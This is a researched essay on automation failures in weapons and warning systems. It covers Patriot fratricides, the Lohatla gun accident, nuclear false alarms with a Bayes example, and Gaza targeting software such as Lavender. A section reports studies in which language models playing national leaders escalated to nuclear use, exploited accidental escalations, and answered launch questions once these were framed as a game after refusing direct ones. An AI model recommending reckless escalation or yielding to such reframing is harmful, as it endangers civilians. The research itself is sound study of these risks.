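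Hawley thinks training is the remedy, although a demanding one. Operators need long practice with difficult cases, including ones where the system is wrong. They also need to stay alert in a job that a general at the Army's air-defence school described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers people very bad at this kind of monitoring and says that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

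Automation bias only partly explains the Tornado shootdown. The crew also had little to check the system's output against, because they had no unencrypted IFF codes and a poor view of the surrounding airspace. Analysts who rely on Maven can be in the same position if they see a proposed target without the evidence behind it.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured fifteen others at Lohatla, an army training ground. It was one of eight guns standing 20 metres apart in a line facing north. Technicians had just repaired the gun, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon. When the crew next fired it, it swung 90 degrees to the left, towards the neighbouring positions. The deaths did not result from anyone trusting a screen.

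First reports suggested that the gun was out of control for some time. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described it spraying hundreds of shells and emptying both its magazines while an officer tried to stop it. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a very different account. The burst lasted an eighth of a second, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), while *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that Lekota described eight shells fired in two seconds. Either duration would have been too short for anyone to intervene.

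Within days the South African technology site ITWeb reported that the military was investigating a software glitch. Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) relayed a further claim that the gun was running under fully automatic control, which it was not designed for, after upgrades made without Oerlikon's involvement. Many readers abroad would have learned of the accident this way, as a case of a killer robot.

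In January 2008, a military board of inquiry and a police investigation both found that the cause was mechanical and ruled out software and negligence. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive had broken. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it.

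The sheared pins are decent evidence for a mechanical cause, and the software theory rested on little more than early speculation. The finding of no negligence is less well supported. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the gun appeared to lack end-stops, which would have kept it from swinging outside its permitted arc and cut its power. If he was right, the accident that began with a broken pin became deadly because somebody failed to fit a standard safety device. The military was also judging its own conduct, although the police found no negligence either.

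### One fault in many weapons

Ten of the 48 guns were broken, so it is easy to imagine a bigger accident. But each pin had to wear out or break separately, whereas a software fault is in every copy from the day it is installed.

Paul Scharre, who had earlier helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, bases his case against fully autonomous weapons on this point in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He starts from a weapon's "damage potential", the harm it could do after it begins to fail and before a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's warhead, range, ammunition supply and rate of fire, and on how quickly people can react.

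He illustrates the idea with four weapons that all use the same faulty sensor to hunt for enemy radars:

- A HARM missile, which a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. It has little opportunity to find a wrong target and can hit only one.
- A Harpy drone searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It is more likely to find a wrong target, but it destroys itself in the attack, so it too can hit only one.
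- A reusable drone that needs approval for each shot may make one mistake, after which its controller can refuse the next request.
- A reusable drone that needs no approval can go on attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

If a military has hundreds of identical machines, they can all make the same mistake at once. People make mistakes too, but Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same one in the same way at the same time. He gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose computers all shut down as they crossed the International Date Line because of a fault that testing hadn't caught. He cites figures showing that even very rigorous testing leaves at least one error in every 10,000 lines of code in most large programs, which would mean at least 2,000 errors in the F-35's 20 million lines. Most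 would be harmless, but nobody knows beforehand which ones would cause harm.

Links between units create another way for an error to spread, because a shared network can distribute a false track. The Defense Science Board still had good reason to want much better links, since an isolated battery could not learn that the Tornado was friendly. In the F/A-18 case, one order moved launchers in several batteries closer to firing. There was one false track, and one aircraft was shot down. If the interference had produced twenty false tracks, the same order could have released many more missiles before anyone understood what was happening.

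Such a failure may also be harder to stop than it was in 2003. Patriot crews could physically reach their equipment and disable it (Defense One, 2015). A remote weapon needs a software "kill switch", which works only if the communications link still works and the faulty weapon still responds to commands.

### What automation prevents

The main reply to Scharre is that air defences also save lives, and some can do so only if they are highly automated. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles killed anyone on the coalition's side. Claims about Patriot's record against Scuds in 1991 were controversial, but for this count the board relied on observations from other sensors. Nobody knows how many people the nine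 missiles would have killed, though one hit on a crowded camp could easily have killed more than three.

Hawley does not aim to remove people from firing decisions altogether, but he defends near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, when operators who insisted on checking everything would be overwhelmed. He also describes how the Air Force tightened control after White's death, barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot protected.

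*AI and Autonomy in War*, by the American military research organisation CNA, rates the risk of civilian deaths and fratricide from the commonly discussed dangers of autonomy as low, partly because armed forces use weapons within a larger process that contains other checks. The Patriot record partly supports this. The larger process stopped the shootdowns after the second, when the Air Force withdrew permission to fire. But the standby rule was also part of that process, and it failed the first time it was needed.

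A compromise that automated the defence against ballistic missiles and left aircraft to human judgment would not have saved White, because the software had classified the false track as a ballistic missile. Any rule that sorts targets by type depends on correct classification. Independent protections look more promising, such as working IFF and the safe return corridors for aircraft that the Defense Science Board recommended. Scharre prefers a mix of human and machine control, but commanders would still have to decide how much delay they can accept.

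### Inquiries, discipline and the Feres doctrine

CENTCOM's investigators found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). CENTCOM officials attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. The British board agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the shootdown, but it identified a much wider range of causes.

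The F/A-18 inquiry came closer to blaming an individual. An Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director, because it found there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and a clear case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both Patriot losses and the Vincennes incident to the way the military acquires and develops software. Hawley similarly complains that serious testing with operators usually comes so late that there is neither time nor money to change the design, a problem that reprimanding the officer on duty does not fix.

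The South African army took the Oerlikon guns out of service, and its board recommended a redesign. A soldiers' union had already demanded independent safety checks, according to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007). The police sent their file to prosecutors, who were expected to order a public inquest. Lekota said in January 2008 that the government had not decided whether to act against the manufacturer.

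The Feres doctrine prevents families of American service members killed by their own side's air defences from suing the government for wrongful death under the Federal Tort Claims Act. It comes from *Feres v. United States* (1950), which included a claim over an officer's death in a barracks fire. The Supreme Court held that the government is not liable under the Act for injuries that "arise out of or are in the course of activity incident to service".

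The act contains no such rule. It excludes claims arising from combatant activities in time of war, which suggests that Congress expected some other claims by soldiers to go ahead. The justices reasoned that the military already pays fixed benefits for deaths and injuries regardless of fault, and that the government's relationship with its soldiers should not vary with each state's negligence law. In later decisions, the Court added that lawsuits would require judges to examine military orders and would weaken discipline. The Court upheld the doctrine in 1987 by five votes to four, and Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that the original case was wrongly decided.

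British law is less absolute. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court allowed negligence claims over equipment and training to proceed after deaths in Iraq, including that of a soldier killed when another British tank hit his by mistake.

White's family would probably have had no claim against the US government even without the Feres doctrine, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising from combatant activities or in a foreign country. Feres matters more for peacetime accidents in the United States. If a faulty gun killed nine American soldiers during an exercise in Texas, neither exclusion would apply, but Feres would still bar their families' negligence claims.

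## False alarms in nuclear warning systems

In 2003 a false track on a Patriot screen led to the death of one pilot. The same kind of error in a nuclear early-warning system could start a war that kills millions of people. Nobody has yet died from such an error, so the evidence comes from alarms that people recognised as false in time.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the American system worked at the time. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and radars later tracked the missile, so each could serve as a check on the other. NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, analysed the data. It sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and to command posts at the Pentagon and a backup site. A land-based Soviet missile would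 have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine could have taken much less.

### November 1979: simulated missiles on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet attack that existed only in test data. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, but without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns on nuclear risk, says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft.

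According to the National Security Archive, the false alarm happened while NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, a distortion.

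Accounts of how long the alarm lasted also conflict. Air & Space Forces Magazine says NORAD noticed and corrected the error within three minutes, while the Union of Concerned Scientists says it took six. Another National Security Archive posting says that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. These figures may measure different intervals, but the eight-minute account is hard to reconcile with a correction in three or six minutes.

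The sources agree that the alarm ended because neither the satellites nor the radars could find any missiles. Staff were also sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

### June 1980: a chip that turned zeros into twos

At 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count quickly jumped to 200, according to a Pentagon document released by the National Security Archive, and in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD told SAC that it saw nothing. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

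The fault was in the way NORAD tested its communication lines. It continuously sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the error.

Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data was wrong. The satellites and radars showed no launches, the numbers did not follow a plausible attack sequence, and different command posts received different numbers. Three days later, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and SAC's crews had to start their engines again. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that the suspected chip, which cost 46 cents, had not failed again in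 tests, although the engineers still concluded that it was the cause.

Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then a second reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when a third call told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection links these calls to the November 1979 alarm, but Kimball (2019) links them to the alarm of 3 June 1980.

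Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, since people had evaluated the data at every step. That seems right for June 1980, but the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, objects that officials might have been jumpier if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time or relations had been in crisis. The first possibility was plausible, since a Soviet submarine exercise only 11 weeks earlier had produced readings odd enough for NORAD to call a conference of senior officers.

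### September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors within minutes that it was a false alarm. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite's sensors had registered as rocket flames.

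Petrov had less evidence to judge by than the Americans had in 1980. Soviet ground radars could not see missiles until they rose above the horizon, so the lack of radar detections proved little at first. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that he didn't fully trust the new system. He said he was far from certain, and about 23 minutes passed before he could be sure that nothing was coming.

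The false alarm also came at a much worse moment. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very bad. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond, so it is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented a war. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and their own expert would have told them that the attack was real.

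### Why most alarms are false

Real targets were rare for the Patriot batteries, and nuclear attacks are far rarer. Bayes' rule, which shows how new evidence should change a probability, can be used to calculate the share of alarms that will be false, even for a very accurate detector.

Suppose a warning system has to judge 100 suspicious events a year. This is close to the real rate, since NORAD held 147 conferences on possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980. The other numbers here are invented for illustration. One event in 10,000, or one a century, is a real attack. The system raises the alarm for 99% of real attacks and 1% of harmless events.

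Out of a million events, 100 are attacks, and the system catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, but the system raises the alarm for 1% of them, or 9,999. It therefore gives 10,098 alarms, of which only 99 are real. As a formula:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

So an alarm from a system that is "99% accurate" has about a 1% chance of being real. The next table shows how that chance shifts when one of the assumptions changes.

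| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system catches every real attack | 1% |
| It raises a tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
| Two independent sensors, each this accurate, must both raise the alarm | Just under 50% |
| One event in 100 is a real attack, as might seem likely in a severe crisis | 50% |

Adding a second sensor helps far more than slightly improving the first, but only if their errors are independent. In June 1980, the command posts' screens all depended on the same faulty equipment at NORAD for part of their data. If officers had treated each screen as separate evidence of an attack, they would have become more confident without good reason.

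The last row is the most worrying. An officer who thinks war is likely is right to take the same alarm more seriously, as long as his estimate is sound. But if two governments each expect an attack, both will be more inclined to believe a false alarm just when a mistake is most likely to start a war.

In the example, an alarm is either on or off. Real officers can also ask whether the details fit an attack, as Petrov did when he noticed that five missiles were too few for one.

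### What AI could add to a warning system

It seems that software could catch some of these mistakes. In June 1980, a program that compared SAC's display with the direct data from the satellites and radars could have flagged the contradiction in seconds. Afterwards, NORAD added programs to check that each outgoing message matched its input, and SAC told its duty officers to compare the display with the direct data before alerting the bombers under most conditions. None of this needed machine learning. A modern image classifier might help more with a problem like Petrov's, because engineers could train it on years of images of sunlight and cloud.

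Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If software can dismiss a false alarm in one minute instead of six, fewer bomber crews start their engines and fewer officials are woken at night. This is a strong argument for using AI to look for reasons to doubt an alarm.

The argument for using AI to confirm an attack is weaker. No country has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train a classifier on simulated ones. The false data of November 1979 was also a simulated attack, so such a classifier might have identified it as real with high confidence.

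Leaders may also lose the time that faster warnings save. A government that trusts these warnings may plan to respond faster, and its rival may then feel forced to do the same. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command whose work the National Security Archive cites, argued that safeguards had already weakened in the late 1970s, when American planners adopted an option to launch while under attack instead of waiting for confirmation. A system that rarely gives false alarms may also encourage automation bias, because officers who have not seen it fail for years have less reason to question it, even though about ten in eleven of its alarms would still be false at the 9% in the table.

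Using AI only to cast doubt on alarms is also risky, because it might dismiss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar concern about people when they asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began amid stray data. The risk is lower for a country whose submarines could retaliate after an attack, because it can wait before responding.

### Language models in simulated crises

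To study what AI might advise once a crisis has begun, other researchers have had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders.

An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five language models by having each one run all eight imaginary nations in simulations lasting 14 turns. On each turn, the model could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The models were from 2023, and one had not been through the training that makes commercial models less harmful.

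*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found much more nuclear use with newer models. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that did not have to match it.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that randomly made some actions more severe raised it to full strategic war, although some of Payne's footnotes record these as the model's own choices. No model ever chose to make a concession.

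GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A test without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it did in the games with deadlines.

The rule that randomly made some actions more severe also produced something like a false alarm. The player whose action became more severe knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action. These accidents happened in 86% of the games, and sometimes the player tried to exploit how the action had looked to the opponent.

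These results are weak evidence of how often a real AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. Payne acknowledges that twenty-one games is a small number. More importantly, the rules rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, enough territory won the game, and no victory condition depended on how many civilians died, so a model that used nuclear weapons may just have been playing to win. Framing also affects how models respond. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but that all nine tested would play once the question became a move in an academic game.

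A larger study, in which the models had no game to win, found much less nuclear use. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models standalone multiple-choice questions about 76 crises. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The researchers come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision software for the US government.

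The two studies' results, 2% and 95%, are closer than they look. Payne's two-player games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions per game. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2% of its decisions, and each decision were independent, nearly half of such games would include nuclear use.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This is probably the more useful finding for anyone considering such software, because an official would normally see one answer and not know that asking again might have produced a different one.

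### Promises to keep humans in control

Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the United States and China had jointly done so. The statement is short and non-binding. It covers only the decision itself, so software that gave a president a false warning of incoming missiles would not violate it.

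In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year.

In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to forbid federal spending on a system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not become law. The annual defence act of December 2024 contains a milder provision, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human action.

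A promise of human control can also mean little in practice. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, in case an American strike killed its leaders. If contact with the leaders failed, nuclear weapons had exploded and other conditions held, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. Humans still controlled Perimeter, but the officers would have had almost no information beyond the conditions that had triggered it.

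### Who answered for the alarms

Nobody died, so there were no victims who could sue and no deaths for a prosecutor to investigate. In the United States, that left Congress to determine responsibility. Hart and Goldwater named no individual as responsible. They criticised the division of the warning system among four Air Force commands and blamed slow procurement rules for its outdated computers.

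Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), put more of the blame on the Air Force. GAO had warned the Air Force about serious problems with the new NORAD computers and recommended a redesign, but the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first alarm. In 1981, GAO found nothing in the procurement rules that would delay the planned upgrades. GAO (1985) later told Congress that the system still used incompatible computers.

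The American public learned of the main alarms fairly quickly. Newspapers reported the first within days, and the Senate published an unclassified version of Hart and Goldwater's report four months after the second. Other details became public only in 2012. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written privately to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and there had been another false alarm on 28 May 1980, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds.

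The Soviet authorities kept the 1983 alarm secret until the 1990s, when a retired general described it. Petrov said his superiors praised him at first and then reprimanded him for failing to keep up his log during the alarm. He thought rewarding him would have meant punishing the people who had built the satellite system.

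## The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. In the war that followed, more than 72,000 Palestinians in Gaza had died by February 2026, according to the territory's health ministry, as cited by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber (2026). The Israeli military used decision-support systems to find many of its targets. Whereas Petrov had minutes to doubt a single alarm in 1983, Israeli intelligence officers had thousands of proposed targets to judge, and one of them says he spent about 20 seconds on each.

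Most of what the public knows about this software comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian online magazine, and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (+972 Magazine, November 2023) draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, and *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on six intelligence officers who served in the war. All of these sources are anonymous. The Guardian also published the six officers' accounts, but its article is not separate evidence because the officers had given those accounts to Abraham (The Washington Times, 2024).

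### What each system does

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, infers that it works by connecting places to people. If a house keeps turning up in phone data, satellite pictures and informants' reports about a militant, the software would suggest that house, which will often be his family's home. The Israeli military said in late 2023 that the Gospel helped it find targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

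Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that its AI had produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas analysts had at times produced 50 a year. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures count targets proposed, not targets attacked. But the pace of attacks rose too. By its own count, the military struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war it struck at most 122 a day.

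According to Abraham's sources, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls the method positive-unlabelled learning in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview the German site netzpolitik.org conducted with him and the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock. Engineers give the software data on a few confirmed militants, and it scores everybody else by how closely they resemble those militants. The military then picks a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

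A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists features that could raise a person's score in a system like Lavender, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. The book does not name Lavender, and Human Rights Watch has cautioned that outsiders cannot fully see what information Lavender uses. If Lavender does use such features, a war would make it less reliable, because people who flee their homes also move often and borrow phones.

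The training data may also have caused errors. A source who worked with the data team told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. Software trained on them would give higher scores to other civilians who communicate in similar ways.

A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracks people the military has marked and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have entered his family home. The sources say the army usually attacked people at home, at night, because they were easiest to find there. One officer said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

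### The officers' claims and the military's answers

| Claim | Who makes it | The Israeli military's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four of the six officers | No kill list exists. Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives |
| About one marked person in ten was not a militant | Officers describing an internal check | The military uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives |
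| Reviewers took about 20 seconds and checked only that the target was a man | A senior officer, "B.", gave the time; other officers also described the check | An analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate |
| Rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior operative | Two officers, one for each figure | Officers assess each strike individually and do not attack if the expected harm is excessive |
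| The army systematically bombed suspects in their homes | Several officers | The military rejects any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands, and says Hamas operates from civilian buildings |

Some of these answers do not contradict the claims. Israel has described Lavender as a glorified Excel sheet, according to *Stop Saying "AI"*. Even if it is only a database, officers under pressure could still treat its entries as orders. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks this is roughly what happened. He thinks the military is describing how the tools are supposed to work, while the officers are describing how people used them. He also notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second claim.

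To support the officers' account, Elliott calculates from military statements that the air force hit about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours. He guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, which would give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target. That might be enough for a rocket site the army had watched for years, but it seems very short for an unfamiliar house. Another military figure, 2,687 targets in five days, implies a slower pace of about 22 an hour. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied beneath Elliott's article that not every target needs a lawyer's review, and that nobody should treat unnamed sources' claims as established fact.

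Cox's second point has become a little weaker since 2024, because more soldiers have talked. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises testimonies that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz collected from former intelligence personnel. Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper, summarises a Le Monde report based on the work of Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that has gathered about 200 testimonies since the war began. Both articles describe looser rules and large expected civilian tolls, but they do much less to confirm the error rate or the 20-second figure. Later research has not confirmed those figures either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites earlier work for the 10% error rate, and Woodcock and Rehak relied on journalism, including Abraham's. The 10% figure may therefore come from the same few officers even when it appears in several sources.

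### Counting mistaken targets

The officers' figures allow a rough calculation:

mistaken targets = people marked × error rate × share of errors that review misses

If 37,000 people were marked, 10% of them wrongly, and the review caught none of the errors, then 37,000 × 0.10 × 1 = 3,700 people were wrongly marked and passed review. The last factor, the share of errors the review missed, matters as much as the other two. The next table varies that share and holds the other factors fixed. The shares in its second and third rows are invented.

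| What the review catches | Calculation | Mistaken targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37,000 × 0.10 × 1 | 3,700 |
| One error in five | 37,000 × 0.10 × 0.8 | 2,960 |
| Nine errors in ten, as careful analysts might | 37,000 × 0.10 × 0.1 | 370 |

If the officers are right about the check, the true share is probably near the top of the table. B. said most mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Listening for a male voice would catch the error only if the phone had gone to a woman.

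The error rate is more than a guess, but the evidence for it isn't strong. According to the sources, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it had correctly identified their connection to Hamas in 90% of cases. Because the staff sampled people already marked, the other 10% estimates the share of marked people who were misidentified, which is the figure this calculation needs. If the sample was 300 people, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, which would put the top row between about 2,400 and 5,000.

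A more serious problem is that the staff may have counted some civilians as correct identifications. If they accepted a police officer on the Hamas government's payroll as a Hamas operative, they recorded a success, even though police officers are normally civilians under the law of war.

The 37,000 and the 10% may also come from different settings of the software. B. said that 37,000 was the peak, that the number changed with the threshold, and that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. People just below a threshold resemble known militants less than people above it, so a larger share of them will be innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, 10% of them wrongly, and a looser one adds 17,000 more, 25% of them wrongly. That makes 2,000 + 4,250 = 6,250 mistakes, or 17% of the total, even though a check at the strict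 threshold correctly found 10%. Israel's estimate that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza also suggests that 10% could be too low, since at least 7,000 of the 37,000 must then have belonged to Islamic Jihad or been mistakes.

The formula leaves out how many of the marked people the army attacked, so even perfect inputs would not produce a count of deaths. The sources disagree about how many were attacked. B. said that "we took out thousands of people", while another officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. If E. is right, that bombing barely overlapped with the automatic use of Lavender's lists, which the army did not approve until about two weeks into the war. A third source said that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking systems a few weeks later. On the officers' account, then, 3,700 is an estimate of how many people the software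 wrongly put at risk, and the number it led the army to kill could be far smaller.

### The allowance for civilian deaths

Even a strike on a correctly identified target can kill other people in the house. Five sources told +972 Magazine that each file on a private home includes an estimate of how many civilians an attack is likely to kill. Commanders set a limit on that number. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", for example, officers could strike any target if the estimate was five civilian deaths or fewer.

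The Lavender sources say that after 7 October the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior operative, where earlier rules had allowed none. B. recalled that the limit started at 15, fell to five after a week and later rose again. Officers said the army approved strikes on a few senior commanders that were expected to kill more than 100 civilians. General Peter Gersten said that in the American campaign against Islamic State the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of CENTCOM for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

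An officer called A. gave the example of one Hamas operative at home with ten civilians. Suppose the army carries out 1,000 strikes on houses like that and everyone inside dies:

- If every identification is correct, the strikes kill 1,000 operatives and 10,000 civilians.
- If 10% of the identifications are wrong, they kill 900 operatives and 10,100 civilians. The 100 mistaken strikes account for 1,100 of the civilians, namely 100 wrongly marked men and the 1,000 people living with them.

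In the second case, error-free software would have saved those 1,100 people, about 11% of the civilians killed. The other 9,000 died in strikes on correctly identified targets. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would have ruled out all 1,000 strikes. When the limit dropped, B. complained that the army could no longer bomb a house if the whole family was home.

The allowance of 15 civilian deaths per junior target was a maximum, which some critics confuse with an average. It permitted up to 1,500 civilian deaths for every 100 junior targets, but Rehak says it meant at least 1,500. If the army had attacked all 37,000 people and killed 15 civilians each time, 555,000 civilians would have died, nearly a quarter of Gaza's population and several times the recorded toll for the whole war. According to UN figures for the first month, more than half of the dead, 6,120 people, came from 1,340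 families, an average of between four and five per family. This is only a rough guide to deaths per strike because it counts families rather than strikes.

The predictions could also be too low. Abraham reports that automated software miscounted the people in each household, and B. said that in the first week nobody really counted the residents because nobody could tell who was home. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the army used phone data to estimate what share of an area's residents had left, and struck some large buildings once the figure reached about 75%. But an area's average can be far off for a single building, especially if displaced families have moved into it.

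The military denies that it applied fixed allowances without weighing each case. It also denies a claim in *Naza*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, that it approved one strike expecting 500 deaths. According to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad, a senior officer told the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that the levels run to tens of people, not hundreds. The officer's account contradicts the figure of 500 but is consistent with figures of 15 or 20.

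Numerical ceilings can be lawful. An army that requires a general's approval for any strike expected to kill more than 15 civilians is adding a safeguard. A ceiling becomes a problem if officers treat every strike below it as approved, because proportionality requires a separate judgment about each target. The sources describe officers doing this, while the military says it follows the law in each case. The military holds the target files and approval logs that would largely settle the matter.

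### Accidents or policy

Most of the deaths the officers describe were not accidents, because somebody approved the strike even though the file included a prediction that the family would die. "Nothing happens by accident," one source told +972 Magazine.

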